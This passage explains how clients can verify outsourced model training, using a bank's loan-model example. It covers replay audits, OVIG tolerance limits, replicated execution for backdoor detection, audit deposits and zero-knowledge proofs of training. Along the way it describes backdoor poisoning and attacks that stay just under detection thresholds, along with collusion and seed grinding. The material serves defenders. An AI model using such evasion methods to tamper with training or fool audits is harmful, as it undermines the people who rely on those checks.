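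Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, using 18 segments of 1,000 steps. Checking 1% of the examples in each segment revealed several kinds of false transcript, including one that joined two separate training runs. These tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the training. A verifier can't test for memorisation of examples it doesn't know about. Training on a large amount of secret extra data moves the weights suspiciously far, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The method would probably catch firm B if it skipped half the loan files, but would probably miss a few hundred forged files added by an employee.

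### Why two honest runs differ

Even when the provider is honest, replaying part of a training run often gives slightly different numbers, because the two computers round their sums in a different order. The bank therefore can't rely on comparing hashes alone.

For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. A GPU splits long sums into parts that it calculates at the same time, and different GPUs split them differently.

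Jia, Yaghini and colleagues report that the difference between the two runs is close to zero after one step but grows in proportion to the number of steps. Since even a tiny difference changes a checkpoint's hash, the bank has to make the runs match exactly or decide how large a difference to accept.

One way to make them match is to fix the order of the sums. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepOps, a software library that does this. When multiplying two matrices, it calculates many entries of the result at once but adds up the terms of each entry in a fixed order. This leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, training a model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer, and fine-tuning one with 8 billion took 126% longer. RepOps works only with 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, but many models are now trained with 16-bit arithmetic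 on several GPUs.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results and records which way it rounded the ones that matter. An auditor on different hardware copies those choices, so small differences can't build up. Arun and colleagues report that this makes training 20% to 40% slower and produces 18 megabytes of records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Over the bank's 10,000 steps, that would be 180 gigabytes. They also object that the method assumes rounding errors never spread beyond the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee.

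### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If honest runs of the same training job give exactly the same result, a client with very little computing power can settle a dispute between two providers. In Verde, the client pays both providers to do the whole job and accepts the model if the hashes of their models match. If the hashes differ, a referee, which can be the client itself, finds the point where the two runs diverged.

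Suppose the bank hires firm B and firm C. Each sends the hashes of 100 checkpoints, taken every 100 steps. The hashes match up to step 4,300 but differ at step 4,400. Both firms rerun those 100 steps and send a hash for each one, which shows that they first disagree at step 4,371. They then list the hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, in that step.

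The referee looks at the first operation on which the lists differ. If the firms disagree about the operation itself or its inputs, the referee can use the model's design and the earlier commitments to tell who is wrong. If they disagree only about the result, the referee runs that one operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

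One honest provider is enough to make the client accept the right model, even if all the others cheat. But if every provider returns the same wrong model, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Arun and colleagues warn that providers may share faults if they rent machines from the same data centre.

Verde also needs reproducible arithmetic, which RepOps provides. Two firms fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with RepOps would use about 4.5 times as much GPU time as one firm fine-tuning it normally.

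### Accepting differences no larger than honest ones

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lets each computer add numbers in its own order and rejects a replay only if the difference is larger than hardware produces in honest runs. The checker measures this difference by comparing gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's loss. It calculates one gradient at the provider's checkpoint and another at the replayed checkpoint, using the same batch of data for both.

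It then sorts the differences across all the weights and compares them with limits at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. A single average could hide a large change to a few weights. Comparing the weights directly could also miss tampering, because training programs often clip or scale down a step before applying it.

The limits come from a calibration run before the job. The client, or someone it appoints, trains honestly for a few intervals, replays them on several kinds of GPU and records the largest differences. Su and colleagues used ten GPU models from NVIDIA and AMD. For the attack tests, they multiplied the limits by three as a safety margin.

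Even without this margin, honest training exceeded the limits in at most 0.433% of the steps after calibration. With the margin, when Su and colleagues calibrated the limits on mathematics problems and applied them to general instructions, they wrongly rejected 1.1% of intervals. At that rate, if the bank checked 50 intervals, an honest firm B would have about a 42% chance of failing at least one. The bank should therefore calibrate the limits on its own loan files.

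#### Five attacks

Su and colleagues tested five classes of attack:

- The provider skips one of the ten parts of each batch.
- It reuses an old gradient instead of calculating a new one.
- It calculates with 16-bit numbers but claims to have used 32-bit ones.
- It changes the data slightly, for example by replacing one word or part of a word with its neighbour.
- It adds a push towards a wrong answer of its choice, made as strong as the limits allow.

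They tried the first four on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator, with checkpoints between 1 and 4,000 steps apart. In each test, they tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals and checked all 1,000. OVIG rejected every altered interval and no unaltered ones. These results apply only to checked intervals, so an attack on an unchecked one would still succeed.

The fifth attack is the hardest test, because the attacker knows the limits and stays within them. Su and colleagues chose 100 predictions that were especially easy to change on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The attack changed 86% of them when there was no check, but none when it stayed within OVIG's limits. Within those limits, it typically moved a prediction about 1/70,000 of the way to the wrong answer. The attack lasted only 100 steps, but even if its effect grew in proportion over 10,000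 steps, it would move a prediction well under 1% of the way.

A similar attack on an image classifier changed all ten of its target predictions while accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Su and colleagues also ran the fifth attack on Qwen3-4B within the limits set by older methods. The memorisation test by Choi and colleagues did not reduce the attack's success rate. A version of proof-of-learning stopped the attack completely with a checkpoint at every step, but had no effect with one every 2,000 steps. These experiments compared the acceptance rules, not the complete systems.

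#### Cost and assumptions

OVIG added 14.3% to the computation required for training, not counting calibration. This figure is for a simulated run of a million steps that trained about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart and a committee of five checking 5% of the intervals.

OVIG cut the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes, a factor of 1,996, almost entirely by keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step. It still blocked the attacks with checkpoints that far apart, which is harder to achieve than the storage reduction.

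OVIG relies on several assumptions:

- Most of the committee members who replay the intervals are honest.
- The provider cares about money, so the threat of losing a deposit influences it.
- Whoever calibrates the limits does so honestly.
- The cheating changes the gradients enough to exceed the limits.

Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser state. Someone who altered its running totals might misdirect later steps even though each step followed the rules. The method also doesn't protect the data during a check. The bank couldn't show its borrowers' files to a committee of strangers, so it would have to do the replay itself or hire a firm it already trusts with those files.

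### Replaying steps as training happens

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) put the checking program on the trainer's own machines. The program replays random steps during training and writes a signed record that anyone can check later without a GPU. Liu and Sharma mainly want to let researchers prove claims about their models without asking readers to repeat the training.

For every step, the program records hashes of the data and the optimiser state, and a short summary of the weights called a sketch. It makes the sketch by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed, narrower table and hashing the result. An attacker can change the weights without changing the sketch, but Liu and Sharma prove that this requires altering many weights. Random checks of individual weights are therefore likely to find the change.

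The program records the state before and after each step, and only then decides whether to replay the step. It bases the decision on a random number calculated from the record, and at the usual setting it replays 1% of steps. The trainer can't keep restarting to get more favorable random choices, because each run uses a number that is valid for one attempt and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

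The bank could use the record to check whether firm B had trained on any of the 2,000 test files (an inclusion query) or had skipped the files from one broker (an exclusion query). The queries compare fingerprints of short passages, so they would probably miss a reworded file. Someone who has the model but not its training data can check only for undeclared additions.

Liu and Sharma trained models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, running the program made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Those tests split the training between two GPUs, which often wait for each other, so the program could do much of its work during the pauses.

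When it replayed 1% of steps, the system almost always detected data tampering at the levels that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. It is much less likely to detect a brief attack, because a single bad step has a 99% chance of not being replayed. An attacker would have to tamper with about 300 steps before the chance of detection reached 95%.

The method depends on the program that writes the record, which runs on the trainer's computer and contains secret keys protected by obfuscation. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate this program, copy its code or change it without spoiling the record. If firm B extracted the keys, it could forge records, just as it could with a stolen attestation key. The bank wouldn't have to trust a chip maker, but it would have to trust that the obfuscation is strong enough. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses mathematical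 proofs instead, but they chose obfuscation because it is faster.

### Giving the same work to several clouds

A client that has neither a trusted computer nor an obfuscated program can use several cloud companies to check one another's work. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), one company trains the whole model in short segments. The client also sends randomly chosen segments to other companies and compares the resulting models.

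Honest companies start from the same checkpoint and follow the same instructions, so their models should behave alike. A company that adds a backdoor must also teach its model a second task, which changes the model's behaviour. To measure this, the client hides parts of some test examples and compares how the models' answers change. It then looks for the group of most similar models and tests whether each company's model belongs to it.

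In the main experiments, 8 of 16 servers each planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly (99.6%). It caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one honest server. Most of the experiments used small image classifiers. The measure of behaviour works only for models that choose from a fixed set of answers, as the bank's model does, so it wouldn't work for a chatbot.

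The method needed about six honest servers to be more than 95% accurate. If the bank had 15 extra companies each repeat the same 5% of the training, it would pay for 75% more computing. A backdoor planted in one step would still have a 95% chance of falling outside the repeated segments. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues think such a backdoor might fade during later training.

#### If the clouds collude

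The high accuracy assumes that malicious companies work separately and plant different backdoors. If they all return the same bad model, their models are even more alike than the honest ones. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues tried this with 15 models, five of them identical and backdoored. The method still identified the backdoored models because the ten honest ones formed the larger group. The researchers warn that the method could make many mistakes if colluding companies match or outnumber honest ones. It might then accept the backdoored models as normal and flag the honest ones.

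A careful attacker may also succeed alone. Su and colleagues' fifth attack still changed 64% of its targets when they tested it against this method with one malicious server and six honest ones. Verde needs only one honest provider and leaves no margin of error for an attacker to exploit, but it requires reproducible arithmetic, which the client has to pay for.

### Audit odds and deposits

Suppose firm B tampers with just one of the bank's 1,000 intervals, and the bank checks 50. The bank will miss the bad interval 95% of the time. To make up for these odds, it can require a deposit that firm B loses if it fails a check. If G is what firm B gains by getting away with cheating and D is the deposit, cheating has a negative expected return when

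0.05 × D > 0.95 × G

so D must be more than 19 times G.

The deposit can be much smaller if firm B has to tamper with more intervals.

| Bad intervals out of 1,000 | Chance that 50 checks miss them all | Deposit needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19 |
| 10 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 833 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The last row shows the firm that does a sixth of the work. With that much computing, it can run at most about 167 of the intervals as agreed, so it has to invent the rest. Even if the bank checked only one interval, it would catch the firm 83% of the time.

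Su and colleagues give a fuller condition that includes the provider's fee:

(p − η)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V

Here p is the chance of detecting the cheating and η is the chance that an honest provider fails by accident. R is the fee, L is the deposit, S is the computing cost the cheater saves, and V is anything else it gains if it isn't caught. The saving counts in full because the provider keeps it even if the client later rejects the work.

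On a job that takes $600 of computing, a firm that does only a sixth of the work saves $500 but is almost certain to lose its fee, which must exceed $600 for honest work to be profitable. Skipping a single interval saves 60 cents, and if the chance of detection is 5% and there are no false alarms, a combined fee and deposit of just over $12 makes skipping it unprofitable. The bank could therefore deter a firm from skipping work to save money without requiring a deposit, just by refusing to pay for work that fails a check.

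A saboteur's gain doesn't depend on the cost of computing. If the crooked broker could make $1 million from a backdoor, and someone at firm B could plant it in one interval, the fee and deposit together would have to exceed $19 million, or about $21 million with a 0.5% chance of false rejection. No sensible firm would put up that much for a $600 job. The deposit also belongs to firm B, so a bribed employee or an intruder with a stolen key wouldn't lose it.

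A saboteur might need only one interval to plant a backdoor. An interval covers 300 files, and in one experiment 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger, though they were spread throughout the training. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues found that a backdoor planted only at the beginning of training disappeared later, so a saboteur would do better to attack near the end. The bank should therefore always replay the last few intervals as well as its random sample. If the saboteur had to spread the attack over 50 of the other intervals to make it last, the bank would miss it about 7% of the time.

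For a job this small, the bank could also pay another firm about $600 to replay all 1,000 intervals. To go undetected, a saboteur's changes would then have to be small enough to pass as rounding differences. For a training run that costs millions, a full replay is rarely practical, and a random sample gives little protection against someone who needs to corrupt only one interval.

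## Mathematical proofs that training was done as agreed

If the bank replays 50 of 1,000 intervals, it has only a 5% chance of catching a saboteur who altered just one. A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step. It shows that the provider ran the agreed program on the agreed data, without revealing anything else about the data or the model. The bank doesn't have to repeat any of the training or trust a chip maker. However, producing the proof for a large model can take the provider thousands of times as long as the training.

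### One training step as equations

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and makes a prediction by multiplying its input x by w. The correct answer is y. With a learning rate of 1/8, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error is

p = w × x

e = p − y

g = e × x

8w′ = 8w − g

where p is the prediction, e the error, g the gradient and w′ the new weight. If w is 3, x is 2 and y is 10, then the prediction is 6, the error is −4, the gradient is −8 and the new weight is 4. The next prediction would be 8, which is closer to 10.

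Cryptographers call these equations constraints. Any numbers that satisfy all four describe a correct training step. If firm B skipped the update and reported 3 as the new weight, the last equation would fail, because 24 is not 32. Firm B could still satisfy the constraints by inventing x and y, so it first has to publish commitments to the data and the starting weight. It also commits to p, e, g and w′.

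The client could check the equations one by one, but a large model has billions of them. Instead, firm B moves everything in each equation to one side, which gives four quantities, c₁ to c₄, that should all be zero. The client then picks a random number r, and firm B proves that

c₁ + c₂r + c₃r² + c₄r³ = 0

If any of the four quantities isn't zero, at most three values of r satisfy this equation. Proof systems do their arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, and a typical prime allows about 2²⁵⁴ remainders, so a false step would pass with a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁶. Firm B must make its commitments before it learns r, for the same reason it must commit to its checkpoints before a replay check.

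Systems for large models use a related method called the sumcheck protocol. It checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, with a new random number in each, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Some functions, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as multiplications and additions. For these, the provider proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table. The provider can calculate the random numbers by hashing its own commitments, so the client doesn't have to be online to supply them.

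The proof for each step links a hash of the weights before the step to a hash of the weights after it. Checking a proof is a computation, so firm B can prove that it checked two neighbouring proofs and found both valid. Firm B can combine the proofs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reducing 10,000 proofs to one in 14 rounds. The final proof links the first weights to the last and can be kept to a few megabytes or less.

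### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

*ZKBoost* (2026), which describes proofs for models built from decision trees, defines three properties for a proof of training:

- **Completeness:** a provider that ran the agreed program on the committed data can produce a proof that the client will accept.
- **Soundness:** a provider can produce an acceptable proof only if it knows a dataset that matches the commitment and a model that the program makes from it. The chance of an exception is negligible.
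- **Zero knowledge:** the client learns nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments.

Cryptographers define the third property precisely by requiring that a program without access to the data or the weights could convincingly imitate everything the client sees. If such an imitation is possible, the real proof can't leak secrets.

The bank does not need zero knowledge, because it already has the loan files and will receive the weights. Zero knowledge would help if the bank wanted a regulator to check the training without seeing borrowers' files, or if firm B wanted to keep its base model secret. Zero knowledge would not hide the files from firm B, which has to read them to train the model. A trusted execution environment can hide them from firm B, and it slows training far less.

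### The cost of proofs, 2023 to 2026

The first practical proofs of training covered only very simple models. A 2023 system by Garg and colleagues handled logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each input by one weight. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a model with about 1,000 weights, the system took about an hour to produce the commitment and ten minutes to produce the proof.

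A year later, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which can prove a neural network's training without fixing the number of steps in advance. For an image network with 10 million parameters, each step took about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days.

Later systems handle much larger models by proving changes to only a small part of them. In LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, the provider freezes the base model and trains small tables of weights that it adds to the original ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, which has almost 17 million entries, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains two narrow tables with about 65,000 entries in total. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system later renamed VeriLoRA, proved single LoRA steps, each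 on one example, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also proves LoRA steps and combines the proofs into one for the whole run.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | All the training | 10 minutes | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
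| Kaizen, 2024 | Image network, 10 million | One step | 15 minutes | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, 2025 | Language model, 13 billion | One LoRA step on one example | 4 minutes | Not reported (commitments: 233 MB) | 3.7 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, 2025 | Size not stated | One LoRA step | 17 seconds | 0.22 MB | 0.008 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | A test of the finished model | 41 to 59 seconds | 17 to 20 MiB | Under 0.5 seconds |

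The rows come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so they are more useful for seeing how the field has grown than for ranking the systems. The proving times also leave out some time-consuming steps. VeriLoRA, for example, needed another nine minutes to make its commitments for the 13-billion-parameter model.

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reran VeriLoRA, which Wang had also worked on originally. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens of text, one step took 253 seconds to prove, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. Checking the proof took 40 seconds, but the original paper reported about two seconds for a model of that size. Text length explains only part of the difference, because checking took almost 12 seconds even with 64 tokens.

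If each of the bank's loan files fit into 2,048 tokens, three epochs would require 300,000 of these proofs. One GPU would need about 2.4 years to produce them, and 100 GPUs would need about nine days. For a $600 training job, the bank would do better to pay another firm to replay the whole run.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Akgül and colleagues designed Verifiable Fine-Tuning (VFT) to prove where the training data came from as well as how the provider used it. Before training, the provider publishes hashes of the starting model, the dataset and a manifest. The hash of each training example covers its text, label, and notes on its source, licence and the code that prepared it. The manifest lists the permitted sources and licences, the optimiser's settings, the method for choosing batches and the amount of rounding the proof allows. If the provider registers these hashes with a third party,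 it can't quietly change the rules later.

The proof for each step shows that every example in the batch belongs to the committed dataset and that the update follows the manifest. The provider can keep its choice of batches secret or make it using a public seed, which lets the client work out which examples are in each batch.

VFT can also enforce limits on the mix of data. The rule for one epoch is

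Σ M eₜ ≤ γ

Here eₜ marks the examples used at step t, M assigns each example to a category, and γ is the limit for each category. In one set of limits, an epoch could include at most 600 medical examples. The bank could use such a rule to cap the files from any one broker, provided each file names the right broker.

#### What VFT measured

One of the test datasets had 200,000 pairs of instructions and responses. With LoRA at rank 8, VFT's model had 2.2% higher perplexity than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, so it predicted text slightly less well. Most of the extra error probably came from the simplified arithmetic that makes training easier to prove.

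Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove on a server with several GPUs. Doubling the text to 4,096 tokens raised this to 40 seconds. Four GPUs combined 10,000 step proofs in 8.7 minutes, and a laptop checked the final 4.1-megabyte proof in 0.18 seconds. When the researchers changed the learning rate or another optimiser setting, the proofs failed as they should. No run exceeded a quota.

These speeds are hard to interpret because Akgül and colleagues don't name the base model or give its size. If each step covered their stated batch of 64 examples, VFT spent about a quarter of a second on each example. VeriLoRA took almost a thousand times as long per example in Xia and colleagues' test, and a much smaller base model for VFT could account for some of the gap. Akgül and colleagues' step counts are also inconsistent, because they describe epochs of 10,000 steps, but 200,000 pairs in batches of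 64 make only 3,125.

#### What VFT leaves to trust

The proof can show that a training example carries a permitted licence tag, but not that the tag is correct. If firm A marks a stolen document as licensed, VFT will accept it.

VFT also accepts results within a small tolerance of the exact ones. Akgül and colleagues argue that an attacker can't exploit this tolerance, because the proof enforces the limits at every step. But a provider might push the weights in the same direction at thousands of steps, by less than the limit each time. The client would need to know how far the weights could move in total. Su and colleagues tested this kind of attack against their replay limits, and a client should want a similar test for VFT.

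Secret batches create another gap, because the provider chooses the seed that determines them and could try many seeds before delivering the model it likes best.

### How far proofs reach today

A provider can now prove the steps of fine-tuning a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, which is work that clients do buy, if somebody will pay for the computing. Proving the training of a leading model from scratch is far out of reach. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) notes that existing systems go no further than LoRA fine-tuning and models of about 13 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and the Chinese model Kimi K2 has about a trillion, and training at this scale can take millions of steps spread over many machines. The paper cites an estimate that proofs would make such training about 500,000 times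 more expensive, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

Existing proofs cover a slightly different computation from the one GPUs normally do. GPUs train with floating-point numbers, but proof systems use whole numbers, so the provider first has to convert the model. A client that receives a model from ordinary GPU training therefore has no proof for that exact model, only for a close approximation of it.

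Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would avoid both problems. The trainer would hash intermediate results as it worked, while an auditor's device recorded the traffic between the trainer's servers. The trainer would prove only the steps the auditor picked, using the GPU's actual arithmetic. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built the design, and they list 13 open problems. Because the auditor would check only a sample of steps, an attacker who tampered with a single step would probably escape detection, as with replay.

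Proofs that a provider ran a finished model correctly have improved faster than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues list a 2024 system that took about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. By 2026, the company Attestable reported 0.019 seconds per token for one with 31 billion, on a newer GPU. Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the gradients and updates, but some of these improvements may carry over.

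### Proving a test score

Proving how well the finished model performs takes much less computation than proving how the provider made it. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable scores. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the provider has committed to the weights, so the provider can't adjust the model to suit them. The provider then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights produce the score it reports.

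The proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 131 seconds. They measured the main operations separately on made-up numbers and added up the times, so a complete system might be slower.

The bank doesn't need this, because it has the weights and can run its own tests. It would be more useful to a client that can reach its model only over the internet, because such a client can't otherwise rule out that the provider answered the test questions with a better model. The client would still need evidence that later answers came from the committed weights. A model with a proved score could also contain a backdoor, since accuracy tests can miss them.

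### Interactive verification of learning

The bank can't tell from a test score whether a better model was possible, even if the score comes with a proof. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked whether a client could check that a model is close to the best available using less data, or cheaper data, than the client would need to find such a model itself.

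In their definition, the client and provider agree on a class of possible models. Let L(h) be the error rate of a model h on new data, and let L\* be the lowest error rate in the class. The client chooses a margin ε and a failure probability δ. The protocol must then meet two conditions:

- If both sides follow the protocol, the client ends up with a model for which L(h) ≤ L\* + ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
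- Whatever the provider does, the client accepts a model with L(h) > L\* + ε with a probability of at most δ.

This is easy if the client knows that some model in the class makes no mistakes. The client can test the provider's model on 60 random examples and accept it only if every answer is right. A model with an error rate above 5% would pass less than 5% of the time, however many examples the provider needed for training. In practice, data contain mistakes and hard cases, so nobody knows L\* in advance.

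The idea also works in a harder case involving parity rules. Given a form with many yes-or-no questions, a parity rule picks some of the questions and gives one result if the number of yeses among them is odd and another if it is even. The class contains models that combine a small number of these rules, and the forms are random. A provider that can get the right label for any form it makes up can find the important rules quickly. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them from random examples alone when no rule fits perfectly.

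A client that has only random examples can still use the provider's better access. It sends the provider a list of forms to label, including some whose labels it already knows. The provider can't tell which ones those are, so it risks exposure if it gives false labels. If it labels the known forms correctly, the client uses the other labels to work out the rules for itself. This resembles the bank's hidden questions for labellers, except that here the researchers could prove that the client ends up with a nearly optimal model.

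Loan files aren't random answers to yes-or-no questions, and nobody has a comparable protocol for large language models. The four researchers also found a class of models for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning, so a client can't assume that checking will take far fewer examples than learning for its own task.

### Proofs about the influence and make-up of data

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) applies the 2021 definition to a different question, namely which training examples influenced a model's answer. If a loan that the model classified as sound later failed, the bank could ask firm B how much each training file contributed to that classification. High scores for one broker's files would be a useful clue.

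The scores come from a simple formula that predicts how the model would behave after training on only some of the data:

f(x) ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the training data include example i and −1 if they don't, and aᵢ is that example's score. To estimate the scores well, a provider may have to train the model many times on different subsets of the data. One group of researchers trained three million small image networks to do this.

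The bank could check firm B's scores by retraining the model on a few random subsets and comparing the results with the formula's predictions. But if the average squared error were 0.22, the bank couldn't tell whether that was the best possible or whether honest scores would have given 0.022. A provider that pays people according to their data's influence could halve every score to save money, and a simple error check might not reveal it.

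Karchmer and colleagues' protocol checks that the error is within ε of the lowest possible, even if the provider has unlimited computing power. The provider does some of the retraining, and the client spot-checks the results. The number of models the client has to train grows in proportion to 1/ε², regardless of the size of the dataset, compared with 1/ε³ for a simpler protocol without spot checks. This takes far less training than calculating the scores, but if the bank had to retrain its $600 model 100 times, it would still pay $60,000. Scores close to the best possible may also be poor predictions if no simple formula describes the model well.

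Other clients may only want to know what share of the training data came from some group. A company selling a ready-made credit model might claim that at least 30% of the borrowers in its training data were small firms. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, by Duddu and colleagues, describes a way for the client to check such a claim without seeing the data. The client first uses a classifier that guesses the share from the model's behaviour, which takes little computation but is sometimes wrong. If the result is doubtful, the client and the company run a slower cryptographic calculation on the hidden data. VFT's quotas can support a similar claim for each epoch. Neither method can confirm that the borrowers recorded as small firms were small.

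### Does a proof remove the need for trust?

If the proof system is sound, the bank doesn't have to trust firm B's staff or machines. A bribed engineer or an intruder could stop firm B from producing a valid proof, but couldn't make it produce one for the wrong training. VeriLoRA's guarantee also assumes that nobody can solve a mathematical problem called the discrete logarithm, which a large enough quantum computer could do. Proof systems built from hashes don't rely on that assumption.

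These proofs cover only the committed data and the stated program. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish the correctness of a computation from the truth of its inputs and from whether the program does what its user intended. They give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Its user can prove that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is really raining. Likewise, firm B can correctly prove that it trained the model on the committed data even if the labels in that data are false.

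The program can be flawed even if everyone is honest. Proofs take more computation for longer texts, so firm B might suggest a program that uses only the first 2,048 tokens of each loan file. If the cover sheet and covering letters take up most of that space, the model will never be trained on the accounts. It may learn to judge loans by the cover sheet, and the proof will still confirm that firm B did exactly what the contract said. A credit officer who read a few of the shortened files would notice the problem immediately.

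Firm B could also choose the random numbers to suit itself, for example to hide a backdoor, and still produce a valid proof. As with an attested job, the bank should supply the seed after firm B has made its commitments.

Finally, somebody has to check that the equations describe the right computation. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a model's advertised design and number of parameters but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller one, and the proof that it ran the model is still valid. They also found a more basic gap in the public code of a system for proving that a model ran correctly. The code didn't tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after they changed the weights. Before relying on firm B's software, the bank could change one weight, one label and one setting in turn and confirm that the checker rejects each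 proof.
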